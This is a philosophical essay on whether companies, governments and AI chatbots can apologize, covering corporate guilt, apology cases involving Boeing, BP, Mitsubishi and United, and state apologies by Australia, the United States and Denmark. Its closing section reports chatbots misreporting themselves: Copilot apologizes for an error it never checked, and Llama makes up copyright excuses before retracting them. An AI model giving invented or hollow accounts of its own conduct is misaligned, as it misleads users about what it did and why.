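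The philosopher Paul Russell gives two reasons why a moral agent might need feelings such as guilt. Someone without guilt might fully understand that she had done wrong but not be moved by it. She might also lose sight of moral considerations whenever something else competed for her attention. Russell compares such people to those who cannot feel fear when they are in danger.

In the example of guilt, a rival called B-Corp accuses Acme of polluting the river beside its plant. A quick investigation suggests that the accusation may be true, and Acme's board votes to take the position that the company is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the new production line, hires a consultant and becomes obsequiously cooperative about other environmental matters. It also gives money to causes connected with the river and begins a long, expensive assessment of the damage. Björnsson and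 Hess match these steps to their list, counting the reprimands, for example, as anger directed inwards and the donations as penance.

All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. Some of it could also happen without anyone deciding on it. Workers who have heard the outcry take a little more care, their supervisors let them, and after a few years this becomes normal at Acme.

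Acme may also apologize without calculating what it stands to gain, because its policy is to apologize for harm it is responsible for, even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. Someone may have written that policy with the company's image in mind, but Björnsson and Hess think human guilt is no less self-interested in origin, since it may have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors.

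The consultants later find that B-Corp polluted the river and blamed Acme to escape responsibility. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess use this ending to show that a company can be indignant. It also supports what they say about guilt, because Acme stops being sorry when it stops believing that it was at fault. A company that had apologized only to quiet the public might well have done nothing.

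Björnsson and Hess respond to the objection that Acme feels nothing. They reply that a feeling of guilt matters to moral agency because it directs attention and motivates change, and that policies, training and penalties can do both. They also address the view that guilt ought to hurt, suggesting that angry people want a wrongdoer's guilt to be painful because pain is disruptive and unwelcome. A company trying to change its values while its habits still reflect the old ones is also in a disrupted state that it wants to get out of.

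The reply about pain is the weakest part of their case. Disruption isn't enough to count as pain, because installing new accounting software also disrupts a company. Acme's disruption does at least result from a change in its values, but any actual suffering happens to its employees, some of whom had nothing to do with the river.

Björnsson and Hess's conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that companies are agents, which they do not try to prove. They argue that anyone who accepts this for functional reasons should also accept that companies can have the equivalent of guilt, or explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply there. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd can use the same argument to deny that companies have beliefs. The second condition is that real companies have the machinery that Acme has. Björnsson and Hess think many do, but they admit that others don't and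 suggest that public anger could push those companies to build it.

### Boeing and the borrowed feelings

Andrew Cohen, who defines an apology as a corrective offer, also thinks that companies can apologize. Wringe (2024), in *Who Are “We” to Apologize?*, reports two replies that Cohen gives in *Apologies and Moral Repair* (2020) to the objection from emotion. One is that companies may have emotions. The other is that emotion may be typical of personal apologies without being necessary for corporate ones.

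Wringe has two doubts about the second reply, although it looks safer because few people want to say that a company has experiences. If corporate apologies are to matter to people in much the same way as personal ones, people must be able to tell sincere apologies from insincere ones, and an individual's sincerity depends partly on what they feel. He also suspects that apologies without emotion would mean less, even if they were real apologies.

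Cohen therefore advises defenders of corporate apology to allow for corporate emotions, and describes four ways to do so. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people can jointly commit to feeling something "as a body", which entitles each of them to rebuke a member who doesn't go along. Hans Bernhard Schmid starts from shared feelings, such as the excitement of a concert audience. Björnsson and Hess offer a functional account. The fourth option, which Cohen prefers, is that the members' feelings can sometimes count as the company's.

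Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, uses Boeing as an example. Two of its 737 Max aircraft had crashed, killing everyone on board. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Calhoun, appeared before a congressional subcommittee investigating the company's safety record. In Cohen's account, Calhoun stood up, turned to face the victims' families and said, "I apologize for the grief we have caused." Boeing's own norms gave him the power to speak for it, so in Cohen's view Boeing itself was apologizing, and the remorse Calhoun appeared to feel was at least part of Boeing's remorse.

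Cohen also gives examples of what would show that Boeing had no remorse. Calhoun might have been secretly delighted by the deaths, most of the shareholders might have been indifferent to safety, or the factory workers might have been betting on how many passengers would die in their aircraft within ten years. These examples are lurid, but they make the claim that Boeing was sorry falsifiable.

All three concern what people at Boeing, or its owners, think and feel. Suppose instead that Calhoun was heartbroken, the shareholders cared and nobody placed a bet, but the company went on rewarding managers for putting speed ahead of inspections. Nothing on Cohen's list would count against Boeing's remorse, though he does not present the list as complete. By the standard Björnsson and Hess apply to Acme, Boeing would have had no remorse. And if Calhoun had been secretly delighted but had overseen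 a thorough reform of Boeing's engineering, they could still have found the equivalent of guilt in the company. The two accounts most favorable to corporate apology can therefore disagree about whether the same company is sorry.

Boeing's record looks poor by the Acme standard. Calhoun's predecessor, Dennis Muilenburg, spent much of 2019 apologizing in videos, newspaper advertisements and testimony to Congress, according to Quartz. Early in 2024, part of the fuselage of another Boeing aircraft blew away because of a manufacturing defect. A column in McSweeney's treats the 2024 apology as the latest in a series after which the accidents continued, and argues that this record makes each new apology harder to believe. In 2025 a new chief executive set up a working group to write new company values, a campaign that Hopkins (2025) considers misdirected in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to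 culture change*. A list of values could start a reform, but Acme's guilt was visible in its spending and discipline, not in a statement of principles.

### What would make a company sincere

If a company feels nothing, its sincerity must be something other than a feeling. Wringe once suggested that a group is insincere when its words and actions don't match. Björnsson and Hess object that this leaves out motive, since a company could say and do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

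*Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) argues that a company is sincere when it intends its statement to express certain values and those values, as they actually operate within the company, guide the statement. Rozeboom did not design this account for apologies. One of his cases is Hobby Lobby, an American retailer that asked for a religious exemption from paying for some kinds of contraception. Its supporters pointed out that it had long closed its stores on Sundays, while its critics noted that it had spent nearly a decade smuggling historical artifacts out of Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with the commandment against stealing. Both sides were looking for evidence of what guided the company, and they could do this without asking what it felt.

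The same test works well for an apology. An apology expresses regard for the people the company harmed, so the test is whether that regard influences what the company does when nobody is watching.

In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forced off a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him. Customers threatened a boycott, and Twitter users mentioned the company 1.2 million times in one day. The airline then apologized, in a manner that a public relations specialist called "back-against-the-wall, through-gritted-teeth." Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, use the case to argue that whether a company is a moral agent depends largely on how it takes in and responds to what people tell it. They point out that anger at an airline, unlike anger at a hurricane, can sometimes start a conversation. They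 leave open whether any company meets their standard for moral agency.

The order of events suggests that United apologized more in response to the boycott than out of any regard for Dao. It does not prove this, since people also apologize late and under pressure, and some of them come to mean it.

### No guilt, no blame

Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, thinks it doesn't even make sense to blame a company. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* summarizes her argument: we can blame only those who can experience guilt, guilt requires feelings, and companies have none.

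If Sepinwall is right, a company cannot apologize in the full sense, because it has no blame to accept. At most it could express regret, as a driver might before explaining that the brakes failed. She still wants companies to face consequences for what they do. The law could punish them as a deterrent, for instance by barring them from public contracts. But she thinks senior managers, rather than the company, deserve our indignation, and presumably they would also be the ones to apologize.

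In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, Sepinwall gives two reasons why emotion matters so much. She argues that to know right from wrong, one has to imagine being on the receiving end, which takes some memory of having been there. She also argues that we blame someone partly to make her feel bad, with "the sinking feeling in her stomach, the internal cringe".

The first reason has a good reply. If the difficulty is knowing how victims feel, a company may be better placed than a single person, because it is full of people who know what it is like to be hurt, and it can ask them. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme could promote employees with a good practical understanding of guilt and let them look out for trouble, as other employees look out for profits.

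The second is harder to answer, because a company has no body in which to feel pain. Björnsson and Hess can offer only the disruption that comes with reform in its place. Sepinwall mentions that convicting a company can make innocent employees and shareholders suffer unduly, which is a reason to doubt that disruption is a good substitute for a wrongdoer's pain.

### The anger at BP

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the sea over the next five months. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans and remembers that everyone was furious with BP, the company behind the rig, but could not find it. Some people boycotted BP gas stations, but this hurt local owners, because BP had sold the stations years before.

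Shoemaker thinks this frustration points to a paradox. BP seems blameworthy, since it made decisions for reasons and some of those decisions were terrible. But it also seems impossible to blame BP angrily. The difficulty is greatest in what he calls the pure case, where a group's procedures lead to a wrong that no individual endorsed or is to blame for, so people angry about it can't simply be angry with the boss.

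Shoemaker tries to identify the aim of anger by looking at what makes it stop. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house. He might admit it, apologize, pay for a van or resolve to do better. According to the psychological research Shoemaker cites, all of these help predict forgiveness, but sincere remorse predicts it far better. The others matter mainly as signs of remorse, and the friend would probably take back his forgiveness if he learned that the man had felt none.

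By remorse, Shoemaker means going over and over the harm one did and seeing it, painfully, from the victim's side. This is slightly different from painful regret that an act was wrong. The man felt no pain when he broke his promise. If it hurts him to think about it now, it is because he has begun to see the morning as his friend, standing among the boxes, saw it.

Björnsson and Hess take a functional view of guilt. They ask what it does for an agent's later conduct, and find other ways for a company to get the same results. Shoemaker answers that remorse is mainly a way of seeing what happened, not a means of producing results, and that a company has no equivalent for it.

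Shoemaker reports an objection from Björnsson. Suppose BP wrote to an angry citizen in terms that showed a clear understanding of the outrage, brought in independent experts, and held regular meetings to go over what it might have done differently. Björnsson says that BP would then even be ruminating, and asks what more anyone could want. Shoemaker replies that these are all decisions and actions. In people they are signs of emotional acknowledgment, but BP has no such acknowledgment. If he began to doubt that BP's apology was sincere, he says, there would be nothing further for him to find out.

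That last claim is too strong. He might find a memo telling staff to sound contrite until the share price recovered, or minutes in which the board agreed to carry on as before. Rozeboom's test calls for this kind of evidence, and most people would say that it settled whether BP had been sincere. It would not settle whether BP saw the spill as a Gulf fisherman did, because BP does not see anything. This shows that a company lacks something people have, but it does not show that there is no answer to whether the company is sincere.

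Shoemaker resolves his paradox by separating kinds of responsibility. An agent is answerable if it can weigh reasons and explain why it acted as it did when asked. It is accountable if it can also take in how other people feel about what it did. He thinks companies are answerable but not accountable. People can therefore disapprove of a company and protest against it, and the protest succeeds when the company changes its conduct, whatever its motives. But people who blame a company in anger want it to take in how they feel, which it can't do. On this view, BP's apology could satisfy the protesters, but not anyone who was still angry after the protest had succeeded.

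At the end of the article he concedes that angry people may want sincerity, and that remorse may be only the human way of showing it. If so, companies could instead adopt a response that starts automatically whenever they do wrong and costs them heavily in the short run. He compares it to a doomsday device. If it were expensive enough to be convincing, it might serve as a functional equivalent of remorse, though he says that companies do nothing like this now.

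This seems to undo much of his argument. An automatic penalty can show that a company is committed to making amends, but it does not involve seeing anything from the victim's side. If the penalty would be enough to calm people's anger, then they did not need anyone to see things from their side.

### Mitsubishi and James Murphy

James T. Murphy was an American prisoner of war who had to work in Mitsubishi's Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The company allowed the prisoners two hours of heat a day, and many of them died of pneumonia. In 2009 Japan's ambassador to the United States offered a general apology to "many people", including prisoners of war. Murphy and many of the other former prisoners who had come to hear it turned their backs and walked out.

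Mitsubishi made its own apology on July 19, 2015, at a private meeting in Los Angeles between Murphy and seven company representatives, which LeBar (2019) describes in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*. A senior executive, Hikari Kimura, apologized for specific things, such as the lack of food, water and medical treatment, and said he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being." Then all seven stood and bowed from the waist. Murphy found it almost embarrassing and said, "I wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it."

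LeBar doubts that any functional equivalent of guilt could have achieved this. Mitsubishi could have put all of Kimura's admissions into a press release. He grants that feeling may make no difference to Mitsubishi, which has no experiences, but it clearly made a difference to Murphy. Björnsson and Hess ask what an agent needs to be responsible for its actions, and they could be right about that without having answered LeBar's question, which is what the person receiving the apology needs. Nadia Milleron, the mother of one of the 157 people who died in the 2019 Boeing crash in Ethiopia, had a similar need. As Muilenburg was leaving a hearing that October, she told him to "turn and look at people when you say you're sorry."

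LeBar also considers the idea that employees feel things on their company's behalf. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen compares this to the embarrassment she might feel for her husband if he slipped and fell. LeBar objects that her husband has a point of view for her to share and Mitsubishi does not, so the executives felt remorse in place of the company and could not have been sharing remorse that it felt.

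Even so, he does not conclude that Mitsubishi failed to apologize. Companies have rules that turn what certain people do into what the company does, as when a manager's signature makes a contract. Peter French, one of the first philosophers to argue that companies are moral agents, has suggested that such rules might also work for feelings. On this view Mitsubishi authorized its executives to express remorse for it, and their remorse thereby counted as its own. LeBar offers this as a way of interpreting what happened, and not as the discovery of a hidden corporate feeling. The result is close to Cohen's account of Boeing, with the added condition that a living, feeling human being has to be involved. (In a footnote he allows that a robot capable of the same sort of empathy might one day change the picture.)

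The comparison with signatures raises a problem for LeBar. A signature binds the company however the manager feels while signing. If authorization is enough to make an apology Mitsubishi's, then the apology would have been Mitsubishi's even if the executives had faked their remorse. If their remorse was essential, then Murphy received it from seven people who had joined the company long after the war and had done nothing to him. LeBar has to say that authorization made the apology Mitsubishi's and that the feeling made it worth having. That is plausible, but Kimura's phrase "as a fellow human being" suggests that he was not speaking purely for the company in the part of the apology that mattered most.

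Another flaw in the meeting was that Mitsubishi agreed to apologize only if it could be sure beforehand that its apology would be accepted, a condition LeBar mentions without objecting to it. Murphy was free to stay at home, but for Bovens and Helmreich much of the value of an apology is that the victim may refuse it, and Mitsubishi had made sure that he wouldn't. The functional account is useful for detecting this sort of fault. Björnsson and Hess list a disposition to put up with harsh treatment from others among the features of a guilty person, and by that measure the executives may have been sorrier than the company was.

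### Real but worth less

Nick Smith's doubts about collective apologies mostly concern their value. According to Wringe, Smith thinks a person can apologize without feeling regret or anything like it, but such an apology will usually mean less. This leads Wringe to a second doubt about Cohen, that corporate apologies may be real but always much less meaningful than personal ones.

The comparison with individuals is not quite fair to companies. A friend's cold apology suggests that he doesn't take the wrong seriously, because he could have felt bad about it and apparently didn't. A company would feel nothing whatever it had done, so its lack of feeling isn't evidence of how seriously it takes a particular wrong. The person it wronged still receives no remorse, but is spared the added insult of indifference.

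A company can also do better than most people on other parts of Smith's list. It can pay for an investigation to establish the facts, name each harm in detail, and keep a reform going after everyone who caused the harm has retired. A detailed corporate apology backed by money and new rules could easily mean more than a tearful but evasive one from a person.

### What the two sides disagree about

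Björnsson and Hess challenged their opponents to explain what a company like Acme would still lack. Shoemaker and LeBar answer that it would lack somebody who sees the harm from the victim's side and is pained by it. The two sides largely agree about what goes on inside companies, but disagree about whether an apology has to provide someone like that. Further facts about companies will therefore not settle the dispute, though they can show that a particular company has no equivalent of guilt.

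The accounts of how apologies repair a wrong differ on companies much as they do on the driver who never felt guilt. Helmreich's account is the hardest to apply because it depends on whether a company can care about what it owes. Björnsson and Hess would say a company cares if it notices what matters morally, responds for non-strategic reasons, and re-examines its priorities when it has failed to respond. Shoemaker thinks this leaves out the emotional side of caring.

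Victims also want different things depending on the wrong. People who live downstream of a chemical plant may not care whether anyone at the company feels guilty, as long as the river is clean. Murphy and Milleron wanted a person to face them. A company can meet both demands, because it can change its practices and send someone to face the victims.

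## Whether a government can apologize for a state

The ambassador whose apology James Murphy walked out on in 2009 was speaking for a state. States have all the difficulties that companies have in apologizing, and some others. People who dislike what a company did can stop working for it or sell their shares, but most people are born into their country and can't easily leave it.

In December 1970 Willy Brandt, the chancellor of West Germany, fell silently to his knees in front of the monument to the Jews of the Warsaw Ghetto, and people understood this as an apology. Brandt had nothing to apologize for, since he had spent the war years in exile under a changed name (Muldoon, *After Apology*, 2017). If only a wrongdoer has standing to apologize, Brandt had none. Many of the murderers were dead or silent, and their victims could not hear an apology from anyone.

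He didn't have the whole country's support either. In a poll for the magazine Der Spiegel, 48% of West Germans thought the gesture was excessive and 41% thought it was appropriate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such disagreement is normal, and some scholars think it rules out collective apologies. Recent immigrants complicate matters further, because their ancestors took no part in the wrong and they may not have gained anything from it.

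### People who would not have been born

The philosopher Janna Thompson described a stranger problem in 2000, which she called the apology paradox. Applied to the European conquest of Australia, it goes like this:

1. A sincere apology for a deed includes wishing that the deed had not happened.
2. Without the conquest, different people would have met and had children, and hardly any Australian now alive would have been born.
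3. So an Australian who wishes that the conquest had not happened is wishing for a world without herself in it.
4. Most people are glad to be alive and wish for no such thing.
5. So most Australians can't sincerely apologize for the conquest.

The victims' descendants are in a similar position. They would not exist without the conquest, so it is hard to say how it harmed them.

Thompson's solution is to change what the apologizer regrets. People can regret that they owe their existence to an injustice and wish they had come into the world some other way. This is consistent, but it oddly focuses the apology on the speaker's own existence, when the descendants of people who lost their land presumably want to hear about the land.

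A better reply is to reject the first premise. Suppose a woman's parents met in a refugee camp. She can be glad that she exists and still believe that the war that drove them there was a crime, say so publicly, and try to prevent another, without first deciding whether she would prefer a world with neither the war nor herself. Nick Smith includes wishing the act undone among his twelve features, but he offers those as a benchmark. The philosopher Alice MacLachlan sets a lower threshold in *Fiduciary Duties and the Ethics of Public Apology*, where she says that someone who apologizes has to convey that the act was wrong and harmful, that it affected the person addressed, and that the speaker takes responsibility for it and disavows it. A person can do all of this without wishing that history had gone differently.

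The paradox also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It doesn't arise when the victims are still alive, or when the state existed before the policy it regrets. A child who grows up poor because of what a government did to her grandparents can complain that nobody has repaired the damage during her lifetime, a failure that harmed her but didn't cause her to exist.

### Apology by proxy

Many theorists deal with the other problems by treating a state apology as the act of a continuing agent, rather than as a very large personal apology. A state has to honour its treaties and debts when the government changes, and on this view it remains responsible for its wrongs in the same way. An official with the authority to speak for the state can therefore apologize on its behalf, even if the official was a child or in exile when the wrong was done.

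The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this view by separating responsibility from guilt. A government that has done nothing wrong itself can still acknowledge that the state did wrong, that "our culture" made the abuse possible, and that people are still suffering from it. It can then promise to put things right. Neither the government's members nor a citizen who arrived last year has to feel guilty.

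Critics also object that state apologies judge the past by the standards of the present. Muldoon reports the usual answer, that an apology is meant less to condemn dead politicians than to assure a group of people that the state no longer considers such treatment acceptable. This answer is incomplete, because a state that apologizes also says that the deed was wrong when it happened. But victims and others often called it wrong at the time.

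Muldoon finds broad agreement on what a political apology needs. The state must mark it as an exceptional event, with a suitable place, time and tone. The speaker must have both the legal authority to represent the people and the moral authority to be believed. The speaker must also name the injustice, explain how it came about, and promise that nothing similar will happen again. The agreed requirements don't include remorse, because the official is speaking for an office.

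In the absence of remorse, theorists look for sincerity in what the state does next, such as paying reparations, changing its rules or building memorials. They disagree about how these actions relate to the apology. Trudy Govier and Wilhelm Verwoerd think a full apology includes a commitment to practical amends, and that an apology without any willingness to make them may be worse than none. Danielle Celermajer thinks this undervalues the ceremony. On her account, a nation that apologizes is returning to principles it has betrayed, and later reforms bring its institutions into line with them. This explains why apologies can matter to people who weren't victims. An unattractive consequence, which she states herself, is that the apology is mostly between the nation and its ideals, and the victims are not its main target.

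Measuring sincerity by later conduct also seems to give the wrong result in some cases. Suppose a prime minister sincerely apologizes and promises compensation, but then loses an election, and her successor cancels the payments. The cancellation doesn't make her apology insincere. It makes more sense to say that the state was never firmly committed, because a commitment that lasts only as long as one government doesn't belong to a continuing agent. Smith wanted to reassess Eliot Spitzer's apology after ten years. Judging a state's apology may take longer, since the state has to keep its promises through several changes of government.

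### Playing a role

Even if an official has the right to speak, people may suspect that the apology is a performance. MacLachlan calls this the role-playing criticism. Critics argue that real apologies belong to relationships in which people know, trust and care about each other, and that an official has no such relationship with thousands of strangers.

She replies by considering fiduciaries, people such as doctors, lawyers and trustees whom others trust to act in their interests. These relationships are formal, but they also involve a great deal of trust. A patient undresses for a doctor, and a client tells a lawyer her most painful story. We expect the doctor and the lawyer to show real concern, and we don't call it fake just because their jobs require it. If a formal role can include trust and concern, then people in formal roles can also apologize for betraying that trust.

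A fiduciary considering an apology will also ask whether it is good for the people she represents. MacLachlan admits that this can look like "one thought too many", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A victim doesn't want to learn that the apology depended on whether it served someone else's interests. But private apologies rarely have pure motives either. People apologize to their partners because they feel guilty, want the evening to go back to normal, and know the children are listening. MacLachlan thinks such an apology can still be good enough if the other motives don't displace concern for the victim.

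She wrote this about companies, churches and other non-governmental organizations, and deliberately left states aside. Her defence applies fairly well to states too, and in one respect it suits them better. A company director who apologizes to people injured by a faulty tyre has shareholders to protect, and their interests may conflict with those of the injured. But when a government has wronged its own citizens, the victims are among the people it was supposed to look after. MacLachlan says that its duty to the victims and its duty to its citizens then reinforce each other. The two duties can conflict again when the victims are foreigners, as Murphy was to Japan.

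On her account, a representative also can't apologize for an organization that has refused to, however strongly they feel that they should. They can resign, expose the wrong or speak for themselves. John Howard, Australia's prime minister from 1996 to 2007, would not apologize officially for the removal of Indigenous children from their families. A minister who disagreed with him could have apologized personally, but not on Australia's behalf.

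### Whether the public is apologizing too

On June 11, 2008, Canadian Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologized for the residential schools, which took Indigenous children away from their families and cultures. He said he was speaking "on behalf of the Government of Canada and all Canadians."

Holder (2017) argues in *Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?* that only the government apologized. She distinguishes the public sector, meaning the people who run the state, from the general public. Most Canadians approved of Harper's apology, and may even have felt that he was giving it at their request, but that did not mean they were apologizing themselves. They thought the apology was for something that the government and the organizations running the schools had done.

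She draws a comparison with the football team in Washington, D.C., whose name many people considered a slur against Native Americans. (The team dropped it in 2020.) If the owners apologized for the name, nobody would think that the fans had apologized too. The fans might have strong opinions about it, and they might owe their own apology for what they had sung and worn at games.

Holder thinks Canadians in general share responsibility for the schools, because they benefited from the government's policies and passed on demeaning stories about Indigenous people. She objects to treating officials as simply the public's agents, because it makes responsibility easy to evade. When agents do wrong, the public can join the victims in being shocked at them. The agents may even come to look like tragic figures who misunderstood their duty, which she thinks has happened in debates about torture.

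Holder relies heavily on how Canadians saw the matter to determine who apologized. If a man sincerely believes he did nothing wrong, his lawyer can't apologize for him by announcing that he is sorry. Her claim doesn't let Canadians escape responsibility by not noticing it, because it doesn't address who ought to apologize.

She suggests that the public may need to go through a separate process. Australia had something like this before its government apologized. From 1998, many people signed "sorry books" for the families whose children the state had taken, and in 2000 about a quarter of a million walked across the Sydney Harbour Bridge in support of reconciliation. They had no authority to speak for the state, but they were clearly sincere.

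Individualists would go further than Holder and deny that even the public sector can accept blame. The theologian H. D. Lewis wrote in 1948 that "responsibility belongs essentially to the individual." But if a firm can hold a view that none of its directors holds, then a body can make its own decisions, and presumably wrong ones. An individualist who rejects that argument can still agree that states inherit debts. A state could then owe compensation for a wrong after everyone involved had died, but nobody would be left to apologize for it. The usual objection to paying without apologizing is that it can look like an attempt to buy the victims off.

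### Anne's taxes

In 1988 the United States passed a law apologizing "on behalf of the people of the United States" for imprisoning more than 100,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. *The Problem of Coercion in State Apologies* (Kushner, 2019) argues that this wording includes people who had nothing to apologize for.

Kushner asks us to imagine an American called Anne in 1944. She speaks out against the camps, argues with her neighbours and writes to her representatives. But she pays her taxes, because otherwise the government will fine her and eventually put her in prison, and some of the money goes towards the camps. They cost about $158 million in all. (Two-thirds of the prisoners were citizens too, so the government was also taxing them to pay for their own imprisonment.)

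Kushner defines coercion as a wrongful threat of harm that leaves a person no acceptable choice but to obey. Such a threat needs a special justification, and taxation may well have one, but it still involves a threat. Coercion reduces responsibility. If someone misses lunch with a friend because a maniac has threatened to kill him if he leaves the house, he owes the friend an explanation, not an apology. Similarly, Anne has little or no responsibility for the camps. An apology should admit responsibility only on behalf of people who have it, so one that includes her is deficient.

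Even one Anne makes the apology slightly deficient, and the more Annes there are, the more deficient it is. Churches and companies can avoid the problem more easily, because church members can stop giving and shareholders can sell their shares. Kushner could not find an official American apology that avoids the problem, but doesn't conclude that states cannot apologize.

Kushner recognizes that the case of Anne is open to objections. The worse the wrong, the more reasonable it may be to accept prison, and if prison was an acceptable choice, the threat did not coerce her. She might also be responsible to a very small degree. Other philosophers would hold her responsible in spite of the threat. Christopher Kutz argues that a bomber pilot over Dresden shared responsibility for the raid even if his own bombs made no difference, because he intended to take part. Iris Marion Young argues that people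 who participate in unjust institutions have a duty to help change them, whether or not they are to blame. Kushner replies that both have voluntary participation in mind. This reply works against Kutz but less well against Young, because being forced to take part excuses people from blame, and the responsibility Young describes does not depend on blame.

The argument also assumes that an apology for a people is an apology for each person. But Kushner accepts that groups can be agents in their own right, and if so, it isn't clear why every member must share the group's guilt. The United States could be guilty of the internment even though Anne is not.

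Kushner can reply that Congress chose the words "the people" and that we should take the words of a law seriously. That is fair, but it makes the problem largely one of drafting, since an apology in the name of the government would leave Anne out.

The coercion argument also does not justify withholding compensation. The 1988 law gave $20,000 to each surviving prisoner, and Anne's taxes would have helped pay for it. She could complain about the cost, but the payment did not imply that she had done anything wrong.

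### Cheap words

Political realists don't much care whom an official represents. They think governments apologize because it is easier than doing anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a description of official apologies as a "seductive, feel-good strategy contrived and promoted by governments" to make up for not redistributing anything. Apologizing also lets politicians look better than their predecessors, who can't respond. In a passage Muldoon quotes, Mark Gibney and Erik Roxstrom make the milder complaint that a state wants both credit for admitting a wrong and for the world to stay as it was.

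Muldoon thinks the danger exists even when the politicians are honest, because of how the ceremony works. Brandt knelt as the representative of the nation that had committed the crimes and stood up as the representative of one that could no longer commit them. Those watching could easily feel that the change had already happened. Often nobody can refuse an apology on behalf of a whole people, and if officials have consulted the victims about the wording, as they should, the victims can seem to have accepted the apology in advance.

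He advises victims to wait before accepting or refusing an apology. He admits that this may make them seem ungracious. It also requires more patience from people who have usually waited decades already. But it fits the view that a state's sincerity depends on what it does after apologizing, and three fairly recent apologies show how much that conduct can vary.

### Australia, the United States and Denmark

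On February 13, 2008, the new Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologized in Parliament to the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people whom the authorities had taken from their families as children. The motion apologized for "the laws and policies of successive Parliaments and governments." Rudd then said he was sorry as prime minister, on behalf of the government and on behalf of the Parliament. This careful wording fits Holder's view well, because the public sector was apologizing for its own actions.

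Rudd ruled out compensation but committed the government to closing the gaps between Indigenous and other Australians in health, education and employment. By 2020, the government reported that only two of its seven targets were on track. In 2021, the federal government announced payments of A$75,000, plus A$7,000 towards healing, for survivors from the territories it had once administered. The scheme opened for applications only in March 2022, fourteen years after the apology, and some survivors had died by then. Several states have run their own schemes.

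The American apology to Native Americans became law in December 2009 as a section of a defence spending act. Congress apologized "on behalf of the people of the United States" for violence, maltreatment and neglect by "citizens of the United States." This wording is almost the reverse of Rudd's, and it attributes the harm to individual citizens although the government itself had broken the treaties and ordered the removals. Under a disclaimer, the section neither supports nor settles any legal claim against the United States.

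President Obama signed the act without holding a ceremony for the apology, so probably few of the people it addressed heard about it at the time. In the same month, the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of money and land it held in trust for Native Americans. The lawsuit dated from 1996 and did not result from the apology, so the government apologized and made amends separately. In 2024, President Biden travelled to a reservation in Arizona to apologize in person for the government's Indian boarding schools, which suggests that the earlier apology was incomplete.

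Denmark's apology concerned women and girls in Greenland whom doctors had fitted with contraceptive coils, often without their knowledge or consent, to reduce the birth rate. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized on behalf of Denmark, in writing in August 2025 and then in person in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, that September. On August 27, 2026, a large majority in the Danish parliament voted for compensation, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). Under the law, Denmark is paying for what happened while it ran Greenland's health system.

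About 4,500 women may qualify, according to Noviny.sk's *Dánsko odškodní tisíce grónskych žien. Za nútenú antikoncepciu dostanú približne 40-tisíc eur* (2026). Each will receive 300,000 kroner, or nearly $47,000, so the total could reach 1.35 billion kroner. Южный федеральный's *Дания выплатит гренландкам моральный ущерб за принудительную контрацепцию* (2026) reports that 143 women had already claimed about 43 million kroner from the government. That is also about 300,000 each, so parliament has offered every eligible woman roughly what those who sued sought.

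| | Australia, 2008 | United States, 2009 | Denmark, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wrongs | Parliaments and governments | "Citizens of the United States" | The Danish state |
| In whose name | Government and Parliament | The people | Denmark |
| Delivery | Prime minister, in Parliament, with survivors present | A section of a spending law | Prime minister, in writing and then in Nuuk |
| Compensation | None at first; A$82,000 for some survivors under a scheme announced in 2021 | None, and a disclaimer of legal claims | 300,000 kroner each, under a law passed in 2026 |

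The American apology fits the realists' description best, because its drafters made sure that it cost nothing. Australia's is harder to classify, because the ceremony was exemplary but the results were slow and patchy. It met most of the conditions Muldoon lists, which suggests that those conditions are better for identifying a good ceremony than a committed state.

Denmark had selfish reasons to apologize, and they may explain the timing. The women were suing, and President Trump was saying that he wanted the United States to take over Greenland, so Denmark badly needed Greenlanders' goodwill. But the money is as useful to the women as if Denmark had acted from pure remorse, and MacLachlan's point about mixed motives applies to governments as much as to couples.

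One of Greenland's members of the Danish parliament called the compensation merely symbolic and the least Denmark could do, according to Южный федеральный. But Baker (2026) reports in *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* that Inuit women in Canada hope their own government will follow Denmark's example.

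## The case that an AI system cannot apologize

Mitsubishi sent seven people to bow to James Murphy, but no person is speaking when a chatbot says it is sorry, so only the chatbot could be apologizing. Magnus and colleagues argue that it isn't. They knew of no scholar who had defended the opposite view, but they thought the argument worth making because many users don't experience these apologies as empty words.

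Chatbots lack most of Smith's twelve features, but this shows only that they don't make the weightiest apologies. Those who think a chatbot's apology never amounts to more than the bank's recorded message argue that a chatbot is the wrong kind of speaker to perform an apology, and the wrong kind of moral agent for its apology to repair anything.

### Sorry for whatever you say

The Copilot user who reported losing $130 did so in the first line of a new conversation, so Copilot had no earlier answer to check. It asked what the topic had been, but it also promised "the correct information this time", which takes for granted that the earlier information was wrong. The same reply would have fitted a loss of $13,000, or one that the user had made up.

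A person at a help desk might say much the same as Copilot to a stranger, because sympathy doesn't require an investigation. Two of the paper's other examples are more damaging. In November 2024 a user asked Meta's model Llama for links to its sources. Llama said that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, Llama said that its training data contained no links and that it "shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement". The wording is a decent apology because it names the particular fault, but Llama offered it only after the user had rejected its excuses.

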